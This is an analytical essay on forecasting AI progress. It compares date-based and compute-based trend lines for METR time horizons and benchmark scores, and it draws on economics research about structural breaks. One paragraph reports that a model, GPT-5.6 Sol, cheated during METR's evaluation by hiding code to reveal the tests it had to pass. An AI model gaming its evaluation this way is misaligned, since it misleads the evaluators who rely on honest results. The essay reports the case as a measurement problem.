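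A forecaster could have predicted the change only with separate evidence that methods were about to improve faster. A single multiplier for better methods makes such evidence harder to use because it combines gains from different sources. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models and training recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the same split holds at larger scales, which remains untested, a forecast of effective compute should depend more on the supply of good data than on new model designs.

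### Could research inputs have predicted it?

A stronger version of the reply uses the inputs to research as the driver. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

L is research labour, human and AI, and C is the compute available for research. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the speed-up at less than half, compared with METR's 80%.

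The equation shows roughly why. Doubling both labour and compute doubles software progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so extra compute for experiments could still have contributed to the speedup. A company can keep increasing its training compute at the old rate while running many more experiments. Whether the extra experiments count as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic paid for them because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI started the whole change, but a limit on research compute would still have slowed it.

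The cause of a speed-up matters for policy. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold applies only if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

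Public evidence that Anthropic's budget began to grow faster is thin. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue can pay for more compute. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company sped up. Even if its budget didn't grow faster, Anthropic could have moved compute from other uses to research.

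The useful test of the research-input model is whether it could have produced the right answer before METR published its own. *My picture of the present in AI* contains an estimate of this kind, which puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6-fold and the resulting speed-up in overall progress at 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is just part of research labour, labour is one input to better methods alongside compute, and better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

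Tadepalli's equation gives a similar answer. Suppose software accounts for 70% of progress and the other 30% continues at its old rate. The overall pace, relative to before, is then

0.3 + 0.7 × L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L and C are now multiples of what they would have been on the old trend. The result depends heavily on both:

| Research labour multiplied by | Overall pace, research compute on its old trend | Overall pace, research compute raised in proportion |
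|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | ×1.2 | ×1.4 |
| 3.5 | ×1.7 | ×2.8 |
| 6 | ×2.2 | ×4.5 |
| 12 | ×3.0 | ×8.7 |

The first row uses the engineering estimate as if it covered all research labour. The last row uses the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in October, and the third uses their answers from a few months earlier, which were half as high. The same equation would have predicted anything from a barely visible speed-up to a nearly ninefold one, depending on which figure a forecaster trusted. The observed 1.9-fold speed-up fits either a 4.5-fold increase in labour with no extra compute or a 2.3-fold increase with compute to match, and the benchmark trend can't distinguish between the two.

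So the reply has some predictive value, but less than its defenders need. Unlike a straight line or a model of raw training compute, it gave a reason to expect faster progress before the Anthropic data came out. But according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, which is too small to fall within METR's 95% interval for the AECI. Under the AI Futures Project's model in August, a speed-up as large as the one METR measured also looked very unlikely.

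A comparison between companies would be a fairer test, because forecasters could make the prediction before seeing the result. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less help from AI than its rivals, because its models are worse at coding and at working as agents. If research labour caused the speed-up, Google DeepMind's progress should have sped up less than Anthropic's, even if its compute grew as fast. The test would fail if Google DeepMind's researchers mostly use Anthropic's models, which the essay considers possible. The test would also require internal data like the records METR saw at Anthropic, including how much compute each company gives its researchers.

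## Which kind of forecast has been more accurate for AI so far?

Few AI forecasts have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation of its most influential models. But we can now compare some predictions for specific dates, made in 2025 and 2026, with results, and researchers have backtested both kinds of forecast on older models.

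### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both forecasts the same cutoff date and the same target, including details such as whether a time horizon is for 50% or 80% reliability. The cutoff applies to the forecaster's choices as well as the data. For example, someone who fits a line to results up to 2024 but chooses its starting year because of what happened in 2025 has broken the cutoff.

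A forecast based on a driver such as compute also needs a value for that driver. Scoring the forecast with the value the forecaster predicted shows how useful it would have been at the time, while using the actual later value tests only how well the driver predicts capability.

The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose a forecaster uses a model with an elasticity of 0.45 and expects compute to grow 16-fold over two years, so the published forecast is that time horizons will grow 3.5-fold. If compute grows only fourfold but horizons still grow 3.5-fold, that forecast is exactly right. Given the actual compute growth, however, the model predicts only 1.9-fold growth in horizons. It left something out, and the overestimate of compute offset the error.

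The Full Takeoff Model had trouble with its inputs instead, since compute and algorithms both improved faster than it had assumed.

### Exchange-rate models that knew the future

In a well-known case from economics, driver-based models failed even when given the drivers' actual later values. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three models that explained exchange rates by causes such as money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade balances. Equations of this kind had fitted past data reasonably well. The paper compared the models with a random walk without drift, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is today.

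The data covered the dollar's value against the mark, the pound, the yen and a weighted average of currencies, from March 1973 to June 1981. Starting in November 1976, Meese and Rogoff re-estimated each model every month and forecast up to a year ahead. They gave the models the actual later values of inputs such as money supplies and interest rates, so errors in forecasting those inputs could not explain a model's failure.

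The models almost never beat the random walk. One version used price levels in place of money supplies and incomes. Its typical error for the dollar–mark rate after 12 months was 15% to 18%, compared with 13% for the random walk.

Meese and Rogoff suggested that the underlying relationships might have shifted during the 1970s, with its two oil shocks and changes of policy, and that the models might also have left out something important. Estimating the coefficients from too little data was a less likely explanation. Their companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, took coefficients from economic theory and earlier research, and the forecasts up to a year ahead still did no better. Twelve years later, the review *Empirical Research on Nominal Exchange Rates* reported that nobody had fully overturned the result.

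For AI, this means that even a forecast made with perfect knowledge of future compute would be wrong if the elasticity k changed. But it doesn't show that trend lines forecast better, because adding a constant drift to the random walk generally didn't improve the exchange-rate forecasts either. Exchange rates are also market prices, so traders tend to remove any trend they can predict. Nobody does that to benchmark scores, and a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong for AI.

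### Backtests on language models

In an early test of whether compute could predict AI benchmark scores, David Owen (2024) related training compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. One likely reason is that errors on separate tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each missed by 20 points, independently, the forecast of the average would typically miss by only four.

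That result doesn't show whether forecasts based on release dates would have been as accurate. Pimpale and colleagues compared the two kinds of forecast on 38 models and six benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it, a method called expanding-window validation.

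Each forecast started from either a model's training compute or its release date. The simplest forecasts used an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a benchmark score. This measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models.

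The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were the most accurate overall and in two of the three comparisons. The compute forecasts had the advantage of using each model's actual compute, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. But their formulas had no term for better methods, whereas a trend in release dates includes them automatically. The test therefore shows that release dates can give more accurate forecasts than compute alone, but not that they are more accurate than a model that combines compute with algorithmic progress.

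The two columns may cover different models, because in the date column a frontier model is one that no earlier model beats, while in the compute column it is one that no model with less training compute beats. There were few frontier models under either definition, and some test periods lasted only two months.

Compute predicted benchmark scores better than release date when Pimpale and colleagues included every model instead of just the frontier. In a simpler test, they fitted one S-curve from each measure to the scores, and the typical error was 10.2 points for compute and 14.6 for release date. This makes sense because developers release small models alongside large ones, so models with similar release dates can have very different scores. Compute is therefore better for predicting how well a particular planned model will perform, while release date works well for predicting the performance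 of the best model available at a given time.

Newer work has done little to settle which kind of forecast is more accurate. Epoch AI's 2026 test compared only curves fitted to dates, and too few models have both a time horizon and a compute figure to compare the two kinds well on time horizons.

### Forecasts for AI agents

When Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of future AI agents, they dropped compute because developers no longer published it for most leading models. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings.

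"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities", published in February 2025, predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in January 2026, and 90% around March. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The January forecast was about six points too high, and the date for 90% was about a month early. The paper also predicted 54% in January for agents with only a few basic tools, which can't be checked against a developer's best published score.

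Some of their other forecasts have such wide intervals that they are hard to prove wrong. For example, they expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

We can score both of the trends that Kwa and colleagues gave in March 2025, with doubling times of seven and about four months, by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025. Nine months later, the two lines give

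56 × 2^(9/7) = 137 minutes and 56 × 2^(9/4) = 266 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task suite. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the revised suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes, so the February 2026 rows below start from that figure.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line | March 2025 | 2 h 17 min in November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Too low by a factor of 2.1 |
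| Four-month line | March 2025 | 4 h 26 min in November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Too low by a factor of 1.1 |
| Seven-month line | March 2025 | 3.1 h in February 2026 | 12 h | Too low by a factor of 3.9 |
| Four-month line | March 2025 | 7.2 h in February 2026 | 12 h | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| AI 2027 horizon curve | April 2025 | 4 h at 80% reliability by the end of 2025 | 27 min | Too high by a factor of 9 |
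| AI 2027 on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | 10 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | 87% in January 2026 | 81% | 6 points too high |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 h by the end of 2026 | About 40 h by November | Too low by a factor of 1.7 so far |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2025 | One-month tasks in 2033 | Not yet due | Unknown |

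The line that doubles every four months has clearly done better than the one that doubles every seven. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes both lines' predictions, so that result alone couldn't show which was more accurate. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes only the faster line's prediction.

Later results also favour the faster line. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. When METR added the model to its list on 8 May, the slower line had reached 4.2 hours and the faster one 12. By November, when Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, the lines had reached 8 and 37 hours. The November comparison makes both lines look slightly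 more accurate than they were, because it uses the date of the report instead of the model's release.

The results used to check forecasts have become harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it handled cheating. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Whether a forecast counts as accurate could therefore depend on how cheating is scored.

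### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, forecast that AI time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter reads the forecast as reaching four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. Another notes that the scenario's SWE-bench forecast for August 2025 was about ten points too high.

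The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes at 80% reliability. The error is smaller if we count GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 but METR measured later. Its 50% horizon was about six hours. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, which implies an 80% horizon of 60 to 90 minutes for GPT-5.2. The curve was still roughly three or four times too high.

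The error was small in calendar time. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. METR listed that model in May, so the curve was early by a little over four months at most. When progress is this fast, a forecast can be off by a factor of several on task length and still be nearly right about the date.

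*AI 2027* was too slow on another measure. In thezvi's reading, the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted.

### Driver-based forecasts

Until about 2028, the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues follows the old seven-month doubling trend, so it has the same error, which was nearly a factor of four by February 2026. That error is evidence against the growth rate they started from, but it doesn't test their claim that slower compute growth would slow progress.

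One driver-based forecast, from the AI Futures Project, can now be checked. In August 2026, the group gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one it estimated in November. It was greatly surprised within three months even though its forecast modelled the feedback from AI research. However, the November figure is itself an uncertain estimate.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

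In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In February, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. The tests have changed since January and the year is not quite over, but so far the revised guess looks less accurate than the original forecast.

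Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* put an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Mother Jones reports that he later moved his dates back, then forward again, and wrote in November 2026 that the explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all" (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

As thezvi notes, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. In a later essay, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many forecasters were correcting mistakes they should have noticed months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. The essay puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect one that year.

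Such admissions are weak evidence about which method works, because people write them after a surprise, and the surprises in 2026 were mostly in one direction. A similar survey in late 2025 would have found the *AI 2027* forecasters explaining why their forecasts had been too fast.

### Benchmark results and useful work

In November 2026, Naam objected that even an accurate benchmark forecast can mislead people about real work. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes inside Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues the gap is widening, because the length of tasks AI completes with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark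 trends imply.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives its agents' estimated success rates on research tasks:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

We can fit METR's logistic curve to each month's results. We treat all tasks in the shorter group as 2.8 hours long and all tasks in the longer group as 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two groups. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter group and 0.15 for the longer one. Doubling the length halved the odds, so the slope β was 1, and the 50% horizon was about 51 minutes. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a shallower slope of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.

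By this estimate, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every five months, a rate between the seven-month and four-month trend lines from March 2025. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Naam's claim of slow growth therefore seems right for the 80% horizon but wrong for the 50% horizon. The 80% figures are especially rough because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

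The difference in level is still large. Naam cites an estimate by Todd that the best available models can complete benchmark-style tasks that take 30 to 40 hours, about 16 times the 2.2 hours above. METR never presented its horizons as a measure of ordinary work. It times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that AI does worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

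The usual reply to Naam is that a forecast of a benchmark and a forecast of useful work have different targets. METR's trend line predicts results on METR's tasks, and slow progress inside OpenAI doesn't make it wrong. This defends the line but not the people who use it to predict when AI will take over research. They also need a forecast of the gap:

horizon for useful work = benchmark horizon / gap.

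If the gap stays at 16-fold, both horizons grow at the same rate, and with a doubling time of four months, useful work lags 16 months behind. If the gap doubles every year, useful work falls further behind, and dates extrapolated from a benchmark trend are increasingly too early.

The gap may widen because, as Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The gap also varies widely between jobs, which a single figure doesn't show. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

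Forecasts tied to compute and forecasts fitted to dates alone are both based on benchmark scores, so both would need separate data on useful work to predict it.

### Accuracy by length of forecast

For forecasts a few months ahead, the evidence modestly favours extrapolating from dates to predict the benchmark scores of the best available model, and from compute to predict those of a particular planned model. Most of this evidence comes from backtests by Pimpale and colleagues, whose compute formulas did not account for improvements in AI methods.

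Over one to two years, the choice of fitting window has affected accuracy more than the choice between dates and compute. The successful four-month line and the unsuccessful seven-month line both used only dates. Whitfill and colleagues included compute but started from the older, slower growth rate, so their forecast had the same error as the seven-month line. Starting from the faster rate would have brought their near-term forecasts close to the four-month line. Backtests on other technologies also found only small differences in accuracy between forecasts based on dates and those based on a measured driver.

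Even the success of the four-month line is a single episode. All the outcomes come from the same few companies during a period of faster progress, which favored steep lines, though the even steeper *AI 2027* curve overshot in 2025.

No forecast of the time horizon from three or more years ago can be checked, because METR published the measure only in 2025. But the long-run forecast by Kwa and colleagues of when the horizon will reach one working month already looks too late. A 40-hour horizon in November 2026 is about 2.1 doublings short of that level, which would take until mid-2027 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or until early 2028 at seven months. Their 80% interval starts in mid-2028. The result would fall within that interval only if progress slowed to below its old long-run rate. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next 12 months,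 but had little confidence in that conclusion.

At either rate, AI would also complete month-long tasks before the compute slowdown expected by Whitfill and colleagues had much effect. Their forecast of 2033 would then be wrong, but this wouldn't test their idea that horizons grow more slowly when compute does. Testing that would require comparing the growth of horizons before and after compute slows, using tasks much longer than a month.

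## How can a forecast allow for a break that has not happened yet?

A forecaster can allow for a future break by widening the forecast's range beforehand and by choosing a method whose later forecasts recover quickly once the break appears in the data. Economists have studied both approaches for decades and have found that including the right causes in a model doesn't always improve its forecasts.

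### Why the right causes may not give the best forecast

Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, lists as a standard theorem of forecasting that a model with the true causes in it forecasts better than one without them, if the process behind the data never changes. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, instead assume that the economy shifts without warning, the data are inaccurate, and the model is wrong in ways the forecaster doesn't know. Under these assumptions the theorem fails, and a variable that drives the outcome may produce a worse forecast than one that doesn't.

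*Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) describes an invented economy in which national output depends only on the exchange rate until, unknown to the forecaster, it starts to depend only on the interest rate. A model built on the exchange rate then keeps forecasting from a variable that no longer affects output. Although past output has no effect on future output in this economy, a forecast that output will stay at its latest value can have a smaller bias, because that value already reflects the change.

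The breaks that damage forecasts most are location shifts, changes in the average level around which a series moves. In one simulation, Clements and Hendry changed other parameters by 30 to 100 times the typical size of a shock, and the series looked almost the same. Moving the averages by only three times the size of a typical shock changed it drastically. For AI capability, which keeps rising, the equivalent is a jump in level or a change in average growth. A change in the elasticity k would count, because it changes average growth whenever compute is growing.

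A real example comes from Britain, where a change in the law in 1984 led banks to pay interest on checking accounts. Within a couple of years, people held over 40% more cash and checking deposits. A model of these holdings based on incomes, inflation and interest rates had fitted well for almost a decade, but after the change it forecast falls during the fastest rise on record, and nearly all the actual values lay outside its 95% intervals. The same equation, rewritten to forecast from recent changes, showed no such bias.

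The causes in the model were still correct, but it had left out interest payments on money, which had always been zero until then. Hendry and Mizon report that the equation stayed stable when economists subtracted these new payments from the cost of holding money. Similarly, a model fitted to AI data from before 2024 would have had little reason to include compute for reinforcement learning.

These results apply most clearly to short forecasts made soon after a break. *On winning forecasting competitions in economics*, an earlier paper by Clements and Hendry, also found this. Over 12 quarters, the Norwegian central bank's model beat simple formulas based on recent changes. When researchers split the same period into three and started new forecasts in each part, one of the simple formulas did best. A forecaster who can update every few months therefore needs a causal model less than one who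 must commit to a forecast for 2030.

### Why a forecast about capped compute needs causes anyway

A line fitted to dates gives the same forecast whether or not a government limits the growth of compute. Hendry and Mizon describe a similar case, in which a finance minister makes a major policy change because of a statistical forecast and then finds that the forecast stays the same.

Putting compute into the equation is necessary but may not be enough. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people adapt their decisions to the policies they expect, so a change of policy can change the relationships that economists estimated under the old one. For example, firms may produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. Past data would then show higher output when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation permanently, firms would come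 to expect it and the extra output would disappear.

The same could happen to estimates of k and of how much algorithmic progress depends on experiments. These estimates come from years when AI companies expected compute to keep growing quickly and chose their research accordingly. Under a cap, they might favour methods that suit small training runs. They might also buy chips and start large runs after a cap was announced but before it took effect. A forecast of a cap's effects should therefore model how companies would respond.

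Lucas thought this problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting, so his argument is compatible with Clements and Hendry's. A simple trend may be the best forecast of the next six months and still be no use for predicting the effect of a policy.

### Fitting the line to fewer years

The easiest way to adapt after a break is to drop old data. This reduces bias, because the old growth rate no longer pulls on the estimate, but it leaves fewer results over which to average out the noise. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for the tradeoff when shocks persist. For a forecast one step ahead, the average squared error is

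s²(1 + [λ(N − n)/N]² + 1/N).

N is the number of past changes in the fitting window, and n is the number of those since the break. s is the size of a typical shock, and λ is the change in growth divided by s. The 1 comes from the next shock, which no choice of window can remove. The squared term comes from bias and is zero if the window contains only data from after the break. The 1/N comes from noise in the estimated growth rate.

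Take an illustrative record of 20 quarterly changes in the logarithm of the time horizon, with a break eight quarters ago and shocks of 0.25 a quarter. The formula gives these typical errors in the estimated yearly growth rate, in natural-log units:

| Data used | No break | Growth rose by 0.3 a year | Growth rose by 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 quarters | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Last 8 quarters | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
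| Last 4 quarters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three estimates | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

A rise of 0.9 is about the difference between a seven-month doubling time and a four-month one. Using the full record is clearly a mistake after a break that large, but it still gives the best estimate after the smaller break, even though more than half of the record is out of date.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that data from before a break are most useful when the break was small, few results have followed it, and results have become noisier. The last condition may apply to METR's recent time horizons. The paper also suggests using at least two or three observations for each unknown parameter, which means four to six models for a straight line, since it has two parameters.

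Forecasters can use the data to choose the window. In the simulations in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), this made forecasts almost no worse when the process was stable and cut typical errors by at least 28% when it wasn't. But forecasters usually choose the window with a backtest, and they have few AI results to set aside for one. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that no fully satisfactory method seems to exist. It also warns that forecasters in the financial crisis were using windows too short to include earlier turbulence. A window that starts in 2024 has the same weakness, because it contains no period of slow AI progress.

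### Restarting from the latest result

A forecaster can also keep the old slope and move the line so that it passes through the newest result. Economists call this an intercept correction. It removes any gap that has opened between the line and the data, whatever the cause.

However, any error in the newest result goes straight into the forecast. In Hendry and Mizon's analysis, this kind of correction doubles the variance of a forecast one step ahead, which makes the typical error about 41% larger. *postshock* (2026) also reports that such corrections can reduce bias while increasing variance. METR's adjustment for errors in task lengths cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, and a line restarted from the lower figure would give forecasts 36% lower throughout. Clements and Hendry used the average of the last two errors in their money example, which reduces the effect of one unusual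 result.

Restarting the line doesn't correct its slope. If growth has risen by 0.9 a year, a restarted line is again too low by a factor of about 2.5 one year later. A more extreme method assumes that the latest growth rate will continue, which adapts to a new slope immediately but is highly sensitive to noise. For example, the doubling time from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 was two months, and horizons would grow 64-fold in a year if that pace continued.

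### Averaging several forecasts

The bottom row of the window table averages three estimates. It is never the most accurate row, but its error is always close to the lowest, and averaging doesn't require the forecaster to know whether a break happened. Pesaran and Pick found the same pattern in a larger calculation with 100 observations. Averaging across windows raised the squared error by less than 1% of the shock variance when there was no break, and lowered it by roughly 20% to 40% of the shock variance when growth had changed by one standard deviation. In their test on weekly returns from 20 stock-index futures, averaging gave the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

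Forecasters can average different curves in the same way, but they should do it on a logarithmic scale. If an S-curve gives a horizon of 10 hours and an exponential gives 1,000, the ordinary average is 505 hours, which the S-curve barely affects. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100 hours.

All the curves use the same test results, though, so averaging can't remove an error they share. Averaging can also produce an unlikely forecast. If progress will either stall at 10 hours or continue to 1,000, the average on a log scale is 100 hours, which is the least likely of the three. In such cases it is better to keep the possibilities separate and give each a probability.

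### An illustrative example with three growth rates

Suppose the milestone is a tenfold rise in the time horizon. The time it takes is the natural log of 10, about 2.3, divided by yearly growth. The weights below are invented for illustration:

| Growth a year (natural log) | Doubling time | Weight | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 months | 25% | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 7 months | 50% | 1.9 |
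| 2.4 | 3.5 months | 25% | 1.0 |

The median arrival time is 1.9 years and the mean is 2.2. Averaging the growth rates first would give a rate of 1.35 a year and an arrival time of 1.7 years. That is too early, because slow growth delays a milestone by more than fast growth brings it forward.

Now move some weight from the middle case to the slow one:

| Weight on the slow case | Median | Mean | Chance of taking over three years |
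|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 25% |
| 35% | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 35% |
| 45% | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 45% |

The median stays exactly the same only because each of the three cases has a single arrival time. If arrival times varied by about 25% within each case, the first ten-point shift would delay the median by about two months and still raise the chance of a long wait by roughly ten percentage points. Two forecasters can therefore publish nearly the same median date while disagreeing strongly about whether progress might slow.

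A forecaster who trusted METR's doubling time of 3.6 months from November 2026 would put much more weight on the fastest case. One reason for caution is that the record is short, with about 20 effective data points by joelbkr's estimate.

### A yearly chance of a break

The example above fixes one growth rate for the whole period. A forecaster can instead start with a rate and allow it to change later. If the chance of a break is 10% each year, the chance of at least one break within three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

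A possible break delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose growth is 1.2 a year and a break would halve it. The tenfold rise is 1.9 years away, so the chance that a break comes first is 18%, and the average delay is about two months. A hundredfold rise is 3.8 years away, so the chance is 33%, and the average delay is eight months. Doubling the distance nearly quadruples the average delay because a break is more likely to come before the milestone and, when it does, slows growth for longer.

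*postshock* cites a 2006 Bayesian method that models how often breaks occur, how long each regime lasts and how large the changes are, then averages over possible future breaks. The method needs a history of breaks to learn from, and AI has hardly any. If the apparent speed-ups of 2024 and late 2025 count as two breaks since 2019, the chance of a break would be nearly 30% in any one year, and the chance of at least one over three years about 66%. Both breaks were upward, so they can't be used to estimate the size of a slowdown. The chance of a break may also vary from year to year. If chip supply and budgets are likely to tighten around 2028, a forecaster should place more of the risk of a slowdown around then.

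### Scenarios that depend on compute

Unlike a yearly chance of a break, conditional scenarios give a reason for the break. They give one forecast for each possible path of compute and leave the probabilities of those paths as a separate question. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because a bare probability doesn't help decision-makers see how their choices would change the outcome. Whitfill and colleagues published a forecast of a compute slowdown and also released a web tool that converts any path of compute, in operations or dollars, into a path of time horizons.

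A causal model can miss recent changes, as the driver-based forecasts of 2025 did. Hendry and Mizon suggest starting from a simple forecast that has already adapted to the latest data, and using the causal model only to add the effect of the policy. That effect is the difference between the causal model's forecasts with and without the policy change. Averaging the two forecasts would work less well, because it would keep half the error of each.

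For an illustration, suppose horizons have recently grown by 2.4 a year while compute grew fourfold. A new policy then limits compute growth to twofold. With the estimates that Whitfill and colleagues use (k of about 0.45 and λ/φ of 0.95), the limit lowers horizon growth by about 0.6 a year:

| Forecast | Growth a year | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend, ignoring the limit | 2.4 | 1.0 |
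| Recent trend minus the estimated effect | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Recent trend halved, in proportion to compute | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Driver-based model with its original estimates | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The two middle rows differ because they make different assumptions about the recent speed-up. Subtracting 0.6 makes sense if the extra growth came from something the cap wouldn't affect, such as AI labour that needs few additional experiments. Halving makes sense if that labour is useful only when compute for experiments grows too. The effect of a cap therefore depends on what caused Anthropic's speed-up, for which METR emphasises AI labour and Tadepalli emphasises research compute.

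The estimated effect doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth including. Hendry and Mizon point out that an estimate improves on assuming no effect if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true value. Here, subtracting 0.6 helps if the limit reduces growth by more than 0.3 a year.

### Signs worth watching

Some breaks have causes that are visible before benchmark scores change. The estimates below use figures and formulas from earlier sections and start from horizon growth of 1.2 a year, so they are rough guides to size:

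| Sign | What to update | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending or chip supply points to threefold compute growth instead of fourfold | The compute path in a driver-based model | Growth falls by about 0.25 a year, or 0.13 if only training compute slows |
| Pretraining loss keeps falling at its 2026 pace | The weights on different growth rates | The fast case rises from 25% to 40% if this evidence is twice as likely under fast growth |
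| AI's share of research tasks rises from 50% to 75% | A model with research feedback | The overall pace rises by 11% to 32% |
| Companies or governments agree to freeze training compute | The scenario | Growth falls to about 0.6 a year if methods keep improving as before |
| A new model's horizon is 65% longer than forecast | A time-only model | Growth rises by about 0.15 a year with 12 earlier quarterly changes, and the level rises by 65% if the line restarts |

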